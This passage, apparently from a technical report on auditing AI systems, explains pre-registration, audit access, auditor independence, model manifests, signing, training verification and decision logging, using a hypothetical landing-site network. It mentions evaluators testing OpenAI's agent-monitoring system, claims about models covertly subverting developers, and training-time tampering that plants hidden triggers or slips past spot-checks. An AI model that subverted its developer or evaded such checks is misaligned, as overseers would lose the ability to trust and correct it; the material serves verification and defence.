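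The survey aircraft could have the same problem. Suppose the verifier tests its network on photographs of 500 unsafe sites, and surveyors left orange pegs in the ground at 100 of them. The network rejects all 100, and further tests show that it was reacting to the pegs. It wrongly accepts five of the other 400 sites.

| How to count the 100 sites with pegs | Error rate | Pass mark of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
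| As correct rejections | 5 of 500, or 1.0 percent | Pass |
| Leave them out | 5 of 400, or 1.25 percent | Fail |
| As errors, since the network used a clue that won't exist on a mission | 105 of 500, or 21 percent | Fail |

Each rule has some merit. The second is probably the fairest here, because the network might have rejected many of those slopes without the pegs. But if the developer and the verifier choose a rule after seeing this table, outsiders cannot tell whether they chose the fairest one or the most convenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends pre-registration, a scientific practice in which researchers record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

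Publishing the full rules in advance would be simplest, but it may reveal too much about the tests. A developer who knows that the verifier will use 40 photographs of quarries can train the network on quarries. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article on holding automated decisions to account, describes a way around this called a cryptographic commitment. It works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but nobody can open early.

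The verifier writes the scoring rules in a file and adds a long random number. A standard program computes the file's hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The verifier publishes only the hash, with a date. After the tests, the verifier releases the file so that anyone can recompute the hash. If it matches the published one, the rules existed on that date and nobody has changed them since. Without the random number, a developer who suspected that the pass mark was 1, 2 or 3 percent could compute the hash of each version and see which one matched.

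Kroll and colleagues also combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an organisation show that it followed the committed rule while keeping the rule secret.

A matching hash doesn't show that the rules were good, or that the verifier sealed only one set of them. A verifier could publish ten commitments with ten different pass marks and later open the most flattering, so the two sides should register a single commitment for each test in a public list. A commitment also can't show that nobody ran the test privately beforehand, so the verifier has to keep the test photographs away from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. It also suggests that auditors plant recognisable marker data in the material to detect later whether a model has trained on it.

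### What the verifier may see

Evaluators often get only query access, also known as black-box access, which lets them send inputs to the system and see its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs more than this. Queries only sample a system's behaviour, so they can easily miss a rare failure. An auditor with white-box access, which includes the weights and the calculations inside the model, can search for failures directly. For the survey aircraft, such an auditor could calculate which changes to a photograph of a steep hillside would raise its score fastest, and follow those changes until the network accepts the site. With queries alone, the auditor would have to look for such a photograph by trial and error.

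Casper and colleagues add that auditors who can retrain a copy of a model may uncover abilities that its safety training had hidden but not removed. They also want auditors to see the documents, code and data behind the model. For the aircraft, only this access would settle the training claim. With it, an auditor could compare the training photographs with the certification set in an afternoon.

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Weights and training methods are very valuable to competitors, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges these risks and adds that privacy law and export controls can restrict what auditors may see, and that an auditor who works for several companies might reveal one company's secrets to another. But most of these concerns are about how an auditor should get access.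 Auditors can work on the company's premises, on its computers and under contracts with penalties for leaks, much as buyers inspect a firm's confidential books before a merger. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper proposes that the auditor draw the unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they can support. The costs are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

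| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasibility and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model; company statements; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable in January 2026; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the internals; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | Expected by mid-2026; $1 million or more |
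| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals and training data; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | "Very difficult"; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | "Infeasible"; several million dollars a year |

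According to the proposal's summary, the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Until then, anyone who relies on an audit of a leading AI company must also rely partly on the company's honesty. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled are typical of the rest.

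The levels describe companies with many models and enormous computing resources. The survey aircraft's developer has one network and thousands of photographs. A verifier could inspect every file it received in a reasonable time, but couldn't be sure that the developer had handed over all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* would look for missing material at a large company by accounting for how the company used its computing power, since a sizeable undisclosed training run needs a lot of it. This method would be much less useful for checking the aircraft's developer, who could train a small extra network on an ordinary workstation.

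### Who checks, and who pays

Under DO-178C, a programmer's colleague can count as an independent verifier. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning against relying too heavily on that kind of independence. The FAA allows a manufacturer's employees to do part of its certification work. The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

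The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and published its final report in September 2020. During the design work, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay he judged catastrophic. The committee found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. It blamed conflicts of interest inherent in the arrangement. These employees had all the access an auditor would need, but their employer was under pressure to deliver the aircraft.

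An outside firm has a weaker form of the same conflict if the developer hires it. Most contracts can make the fee independent of the result, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer, and limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other industries often cap that share at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, which may be impractical when there are only a few leading AI companies to audit.

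The better solution is to have someone else pay, which the proposal would require from AAL-3 upwards. For the survey aircraft, an insurer could choose the verifier and recover the cost through the premium. The insurer would want an accurate answer because it pays for the crashes. The proposal also calls for a body to inspect the auditors, like the one the US set up for financial auditors after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts.

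### Practice in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws in its live safeguards,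 but they had not verified this.

Anthropic has come closer to its pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have offices and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. The missing architecture matters for an audit trail because it helps determine the model's outputs, and without it METR could not confirm exactly which system it had examined.

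Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators work on narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's six researchers may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees they can talk to, although Apollo may suggest names.

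thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess. They all concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. That is a good audit claim, because a single logged attempt would show it to be false, provided that the logs are complete. Another is that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion. Unless OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance how hard an evaluation has to push to count as strong, they could still argue about that claim after seeing the results.

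The publishing rules are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that. In the MAX case, a few employees held the crucial knowledge, and a rule like this could have kept it out of a public report.

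Both thezvi and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) conclude that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. thezvi welcomes them as a first step with credible partners, but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI, who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, said publicly that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They have inside knowledge and a dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support at least part of their claim.

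A lack of time can limit an audit as much as secrecy does. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Companies have made most of these commitments voluntarily. OpenAI links its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September, and it has no legal force, NDTV Profit reported that month in *'Robust Internal Control'*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. This body could finally set common pass marks, but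 the companies would be writing the pass marks they have to meet.

Legislation could make outside checks compulsory. California, Illinois and New York have all passed AI safety laws, but Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for more pressure on AI companies, reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of them. He says the draft would also bar states from requiring AI companies to get independent evaluations.

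## Identifying the system and recording how it was trained

The first claim about the survey aircraft is that it runs release 4 of the landing software and that every file on board matches a signed manifest. The manifest names every component of the logic state and gives a hash for each file.

### What belongs in a manifest

A great deal of other software runs alongside a model's weights. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a stack of 48 open-source projects with documented use in production, covering everything from gathering data to serving answers. These projects directly declare 4,664 packages, and the total rises to 11,508 when those packages' own dependencies are included. The whole stack has about 392 million lines of code. For each line that an operator deliberately chose, nearly four more came with it.

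The survey aircraft carries only a small part of this, since it doesn't gather data or train anything in flight. But its network still needs a numerical library, a processor driver and an operating system. The list is longer for a product built on a language model.

| Component | What the manifest records | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the file that the system actually loads | A version converted to 8-bit numbers often keeps the original's name |
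| Image preprocessing, or the tokenizer that splits text into numbered pieces | Hash of the code and of any vocabulary file | It no longer matches the version used in training |
| Prompts and settings | Hash of each text and settings file | Software fills in part of the prompt at run time, so its rules need an entry too |
| Numerical precision | Number format, and the version of the conversion tool | Two tools round the same weights differently |
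| Inference code and libraries | Hash of every package, or of one sealed image of the whole installation | An entry such as "latest version" means different code each month |
| Drivers | Version, and hash of the installer | An update changes the order of additions |
| Tools | Hash of the program, if it runs locally | An outside service can change without notice |
| Retrieval data (documents that a model looks up) | Hash of a dated copy, and of the search index | Somebody rebuilds the index with a different model |
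| Filters | Hash of the rules that block or rewrite outputs | Stricter rules change what users see while the weights stay the same |
| Hardware | Model, revision and serial number | There is no file to hash, so someone has to inspect the part |

Some components work only in combination. An adapter, a small file of extra weights trained on top of a larger model, needs the exact base model it was trained with. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no package manager enforces such pairings, and that a mismatch usually makes the answers worse without causing an error message. The manifest should therefore state which components belong together, so that a script can reject a wrong combination.

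A developer who rents a model over the internet can't hash its weights, and the provider can replace the model without changing its name. The manifest can therefore record only the name, the date and whatever the provider has promised, so a verifier should treat that entry as an unverified claim.

Cesarano and Monperrus also separate symbolic artifacts, such as code, prompts and settings, from trained ones, such as weights. A person can compare two versions of a symbolic file line by line and see what changed. Two versions of a weights file may differ in every number, and a person can't tell from those differences how the network's behavior has changed.

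### Four files and one changed bit

The usual hash function is SHA-256. It turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A small change to a file produces a very different hash. In the usual encoding, the letters "a" and "c" differ by a single bit, but the hash of "a" begins ca978112 and the hash of "c" begins 2e7d2c03.

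Comparing thousands of hashes one by one is tedious, so developers combine them in a Merkle tree. A program joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, is left. Suppose the aircraft had only four files, and someone lowered the minimum score for accepting a site from 0.90 to 0.80. In a plain text file, the digits 9 and 8 also differ by one bit. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

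| Hash of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Image-shrinking code | 40b9 | 40b9 |
| Settings | e2f5 | 08d4 |
| Map | 913a | 913a |
| Weights and code together | 5d08 | 5d08 |
| Settings and map together | b6c3 | 71ee |
| Root | 2fa7 | c49b |

A verifier who kept only the old root can tell that something has changed. With the rest of the old tree, the verifier can follow the mismatched branch down to the settings file, which takes about 20 steps among a million files.

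The tree also lets a developer show one file and keep the others secret. To prove that the settings file belongs to release 4, the developer hands over that file, the map's hash and the combined hash of the weights and code. The verifier recomputes the root from these without seeing the weights. Very short files need an added random number, as the sealed scoring rules did, so that nobody can guess their contents from the hash.

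A root covers only the files on the list. If the developer forgets to list the driver, the driver can change and the root will still match. The verifier can look for missing files by recording every file the software opens while it runs and checking that each one is on the list.

### Signatures, dates and public logs

A dishonest developer could change a file after the tests, compute a new root and call it the original. Signatures partly protect against this. A signing program combines the root with a private key (a long secret number) to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this root. An outsider who alters the manifest can't produce a valid signature for the new version.

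The developer can still edit the manifest and sign it again, because the developer holds the key. A trusted timestamp helps reveal such edits. The developer sends the root to an independent service, which adds the date and time and signs the result with its own key. If the tests took place in March and the developer edits the manifest in June, the service will stamp the new version with a June date.

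A developer could also prepare two manifests in March, show one to the verifier and install the other. An append-only public log exposes this. The log's operator adds each new manifest's root to a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the signed root of the whole tree. Outsiders can check that each new tree still contains everything in the previous one, so the operator can't remove or rewrite an entry without detection. If the verifier, the regulator and the insurer accept only manifests whose roots are in the log, they all see the same entries, and they would notice a second entry for release 4. Certificate Transparency already uses such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

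These methods protect a statement from later changes, but the statement may have been false from the start. Early in 2026, attackers broke into the automated build process of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and published a release that stole passwords and keys from its users. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised build system can attach valid signatures to malicious code, because the signature confirms only that the code came from the legitimate system.

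### Model signing, SLSA, in-toto and bills of materials

Developers can now sign a model with ready-made tools. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a program that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the resulting list. The program can use Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to the signer's email or company account and records it in a public log, Rekor. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an earlier study of Hugging Face, which found that records of a model's origin were often incomplete and rarely signed.

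Two older frameworks, SLSA and in-toto, come from ordinary software. SLSA grades how well a project protects its build process. At the first level, the developer provides a record of how the package was built. At the second, a hosted build service signs that record, and at the third, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build scripts. In-toto covers a whole chain of steps. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of all its inputs and outputs, and a verifier checks that each step's output matches the next step's input.

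A bill of materials is a standard, machine-readable inventory of a product's components. The two main formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. But *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few organisations use them, partly because people have to keep them up to date by hand. It also argues that even a complete bill of materials is only a declaration if the model's own developer wrote it.

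In their prototype, AIBoMGen, the training platform writes it instead. The developer uploads the dataset, the starting model and the settings, but can't run any code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and records the software environment. It then signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can later upload a file and check whether it is the one in the record. Producing the documents took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

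AIBoMGen could suit the survey aircraft's network because it handles image classification. But the platform supports only approved TensorFlow workflows, and most developers write their own training code. It also checks the data's format but not its quality, so it would accept a 10-degree slope labeled "safe". Vandendriessche and colleagues leave Sigstore and Rekor to future work. Until they add a public log, outsiders have to trust that the platform's operator, who holds its only signing key, won't replace a record.

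Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto suit software better than models, because a model can have several parents and its training involves chance. The first objection seems overstated, since AIBoMGen already records a dataset and a starting model as inputs to one in-toto step. The second is more serious, because a verifier usually can't repeat a training run to check whether the signed record of its inputs and outputs is true.

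### The training record

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines a model's weights: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers used, the software down to the compiler, and the hardware. The training record needs an entry for each. It also needs checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, along with the running averages the training program uses to choose its next adjustments.

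Data needs version numbers as much as code does. If the aircraft's developer corrects 200 labels on Tuesday, a network trained on Monday and one trained on Wednesday used different datasets, even if the folder has the same name. The record should give the hash of each version and state who changed the labels and why.

Such links must also run forwards, from the data to every model that used it. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images, and recommended that developers withdraw models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus report that nobody could do this automatically, because no software connected the dataset to the models. The aircraft's developer would face the same problem if it found that a laser scanner had mismeasured every slope in one valley.

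Discarded runs are easy to leave out of the record, but they change what a good test score means. Suppose a network wrongly accepts 1.5 percent of unsafe sites, which is above the limit of 1 percent. In a test on 500 such sites, it has about a 24 percent chance of making five errors or fewer and passing by luck. If the developer trains ten networks of this quality and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 94 percent. A verifier who sees only a network that passed can't tell that it was one of ten.

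The record should also include people's decisions. Cesarano and Monperrus want it to contain the thresholds and criteria that determined which candidate went into service, since changing a threshold can put a different network on the aircraft even if the training stays the same. They add that nobody can reconstruct this history later. An engineer can rebuild a conventional program and regenerate its build log, but a second training run will usually produce a different network.

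### Why retraining gives different weights

Training starts from random weights and takes the photographs in random order. A developer can make these choices repeatable by recording the seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence. The results can still vary because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences grow.

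Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), with the same software, seed and data order. The results differed between types, even with every available setting for repeatable arithmetic switched on, but the team could repeat a run exactly on a single type. Cesarano and Monperrus write that even two runs on the same equipment produce different weights. That usually happens when nobody has tried to prevent it, but it isn't inevitable. Hatta calls exact reproduction a tractable engineering problem, though he accepts that demanding it for the largest models would be unrealistic at 2026 prices.

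A matching hash therefore shows which file the verifier has, but not how it was made. Suppose attackers break into the developer's training computer and teach the network to accept any field with a certain pattern of hay bales. The developer hashes and signs the result in good faith, and every later check of the manifest succeeds. With ordinary software, someone else could rebuild the program from its source and notice the difference. But retraining the network would probably give different weights even without an attack, so a mismatch wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with it.

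Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating out the steps that repeat exactly. Cropping the photographs and converting the finished weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers normally give the same output every time, so a verifier can redo both and compare hashes. Only the training then needs another kind of check.

### Checking the training itself

Tests on the finished model can miss tampering during training. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on an image network in *OVIG*. In a training run of 10,000 steps, they altered 100 steps for each of ten chosen pictures to make the network give a wrong answer of their choice. All ten attacks worked, and the network's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent.

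Proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, checks the training process instead. The trainer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result with the saved weights. The two should nearly match because rounding differences have little time to grow over a short stretch of training. Researchers later showed that a cheater could forge records that passed these early schemes.

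The newest design, in *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), builds on this idea. Before training, the developer posts a full description of the run to a tamper-evident ledger, then adds the Merkle root of the checkpoints from each pass through the data after that pass ends. The verifier then reruns a few stretches of training, chosen using random numbers generated after the developer committed to the checkpoints. If the developer skipped a fraction s of the stretches and the verifier checks k stretches, the chance of catching at least one skipped stretch is about 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

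| Share of the run that is fake | 10 stretches checked | 29 stretches | 299 stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 25 percent | 95 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | 95 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 30 percent | 97 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

The experiments roughly matched the formula. When ten stretches were checked, between 31 and 49 percent of the runs that were 10 percent fake went undetected, but none of the runs that were half fake did. The spot-check caught every run with falsified labels or tampered weight adjustments, because both affected every stretch. It would be much weaker against a developer who tampered with only one stretch to plant a hidden flaw. With ten checks, the chance of catching that was between 1.5 and 12 percent, depending on the length of the run.

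Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mainly because the verifier trained a complete reference model. The verifier used this model to set the tolerance for rounding differences and judge whether the statistics of the submitted run looked normal. But the statistical check couldn't distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, and the spot-check alone did about as well as the two together. Repeating ten stretches of training took less than 1.5 seconds. A verifier who could set the tolerance without training a complete model would therefore avoid most of the computation and lose little.

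Image networks were the hardest to verify. Their arithmetic didn't repeat exactly even in short stretches, and for one verifier the tolerance was 84 percent of the distance the weights moved, so wide that the check could miss small tampering. Nguyen and colleagues tested only networks with up to 500,000 parameters, and they have not yet built the ledger. It would keep every candidate the developer submitted, including rejected ones, but not the private experiments beforehand, so nine discarded networks could still go unrecorded.

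Su and colleagues try to set a tighter tolerance. They compare gradients, the adjustments the training program calculates before it changes the weights, because later processing can shrink the signs of tampering. They measured how much honest gradients differed across ten types of GPU. The resulting limit rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest training steps. A looser limit, set at three times the measured differences, caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, such as skipping a tenth of the data or secretly using lower precision.

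Their method is also cheaper. For a million-step run that adjusts a small part of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, they estimate that checking 5 percent of the run adds 14.3 percent to the computing cost, excluding the one-off cost of setting the limit. The verifiers repeat only 25 of the run's 500 intervals, so a provider who tampered with a single interval would have a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. To deter tampering, Su and colleagues rely on a large deposit that the provider loses if caught. That may deter a cloud company that wants to save money on computing. It's less reassuring for a system used in an aircraft, because forfeiting a deposit doesn't undo a crash, and an attacker who has broken into the training computer has no deposit to lose.

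Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by making two different chips produce identical weights. The trainer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which discards most of the differences between the chips. Occasionally the two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, much as 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way these close results were rounded, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

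The auditor then repeats the whole run, and both sides build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare branches until they find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge needs to repeat only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to see who is right.

The method gave exact matches for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit 1.3 to 1.7 times. Storage is a bigger burden, because the image network's log took up at least 91 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes for the full run of roughly 78,000 steps. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged choices at each step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones. The method is still far faster than a cryptographic proof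 of training, which took 22 minutes for one step of a smaller image network, compared with 6 seconds for this method.

In *SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain design, each verifier repeats randomly chosen training stages and compares the hash of the resulting weights with the trainer's. Because the hashes must match exactly, this check would reject an honest trainer whose chip rounded one number differently, so the design needs strictly repeatable arithmetic.

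All these methods require the verifier to have the training data and at least some of the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case of a customer who pays a company to adapt a secret model. During training, the company sends the customer hashes of intermediate results. The customer later picks small blocks of the computation, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and protected hardware at the company recomputes them without revealing the weights.

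For the survey aircraft, the simplest solution is probably to plan for exact retraining from the start. The network is small enough to train on a workstation, so the contract can specify one type of GPU, fixed software versions, recorded seeds and repeatable arithmetic. The verifier then retrains the network on the same type of GPU and compares hashes. A match would be strong evidence for the training claim, because it would show that the listed photographs alone produce these weights, and the verifier can check that none of those photographs is in the certification set. A match wouldn't show how many other seeds the developer tried first.

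Many image networks start from weights that another organisation has already trained on general photographs, so retraining confirms only the last stage. The verifier can hash the starting file but has to ask its maker what went into it. If the maker collected photographs from the internet and some showed the certification sites, the verifier could reproduce the developer's own run exactly and still not find out.

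## Logging decisions and replaying them

Retraining can confirm how the developer made release 4, but not what release 4 did on its test flights. To check that, the verifier needs a log complete enough to replay each decision, which means running it again and comparing the result with the recorded one.

### What a log has to hold

A replay needs everything that influenced the decision. The manifest covers the parts that stay the same between decisions, so a log entry can refer to those by the manifest's root hash and has to record only the rest.

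| Entry | In the survey aircraft | Why a replay can fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Photographs and laser readings, unaltered | A compressed copy has slightly different pixels |
| Logic-state identifier | Root hash of the manifest, and the processor's serial number | The verifier may replay the decision on another version |
| Random seed | None, since the network makes no random choices | A language model that picks words partly at random will pick different ones |
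| Sampling settings | None | These control how random a language model's choices are, and users can often change them with each request |
| Tool responses | What the stored map returned for each site | The map, or an outside service, may give a different answer today |
| Clock | Date and time of each decision | Software that uses the date will build a different input |
| Memory | Sites already rejected during this descent | The software would choose from a different list |

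The exact input takes up the most space. A 20-megapixel camera that stores three bytes per pixel produces 60 megabytes per photograph, so forty photographs from one descent need 2.4 gigabytes, which fits easily on a memory card. The developer could save space by storing only the shrunken picture that the network receives, but then a replay would not check the code that crops and shrinks the original photograph.

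During a replay, the software should read the recorded tool responses instead of calling the tools again. If it called them again, a weather service would return a new forecast, and an AI agent that sent an email in the original run would send it again.

The current date is an input that is easy to overlook. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared language models' answers on different types of GPU. The prompt template for one of the models, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, some runs received a different prompt, and answers appeared to differ between GPUs in up to 37.6 percent of cases when all of them would otherwise have matched. The team had to hold the date constant before it could measure anything else.

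Numbering the entries helps reveal gaps, provided the developer can't restart the count. The descending aircraft could also radio the hash of each entry to the ground. A hash is only 32 bytes long, and after a crash it would let an investigator confirm that nobody had altered the recovered photographs.

### The EU's logging duty

Many developers in the EU will soon have to keep logs by law, but the law requires much less than a replay needs. Under *Article 12* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, track the system's performance once it is on the market, and monitor its operation.

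The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention random seeds, software versions or replay, so a developer could comply with a log from which nobody can replay the system's decisions.

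The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets the article more broadly. It recommends logging each decision along with version numbers for the data and an identifier for each training run, so that an investigator can trace a bad decision to the data behind it. If the survey aircraft wrongly accepted a hillside, for example, an investigator could trace that decision to the photographs used to train the network.

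Even a log of that kind may leave out the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI work together. Many serious failures arise because nobody was sure who was responsible, or because the person assigned to oversee the system did not really oversee it. In the dispute over Maven, officials said that some staff had relied on it too heavily. A perfect replay of Maven's output would not show whether anyone had checked it, so the log also needs to record what the operators saw and what they did next.

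The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the Act, the duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products under EU safety law. The preamble to the amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance.

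Aircraft are regulated separately. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including logging, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The survey aircraft's developer will therefore have to consult aviation law for the details. In the meantime, the contract with the verifier can require a log that supports replay.

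### Why the same input can give different outputs

A complete log does not guarantee an identical replay. As in training, rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can change between runs.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that the unpredictable sequence in which a GPU's many small processors finish their work is not usually why the order varies when a language model answers a question. Many engineers had assumed it was, but a GPU that repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

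The order changes because the batch size changes. A server handles many users' requests together, in a batch, to save time. When the batch is large, each small processor can compute a whole sum alone. When the batch is small, some processors would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them and then adds the partial totals. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which nobody can reconstruct from the user's question alone.

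He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large language model, by giving it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. At this setting, the model always picks the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, so every answer should be the same. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", while the other eight had "New York City".

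Such a small rounding error matters only if two tokens have almost the same score. Cooper and colleagues found that this happens regularly. In about 1 percent of positions, the scores of the top two tokens were within 0.1 of each other, and a change of GPU typically shifted the gap by about 0.06. More precise arithmetic makes the shift smaller, but some gaps will always be smaller still. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers produced one at a time with answers produced in changing batches. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most diverged almost immediately.

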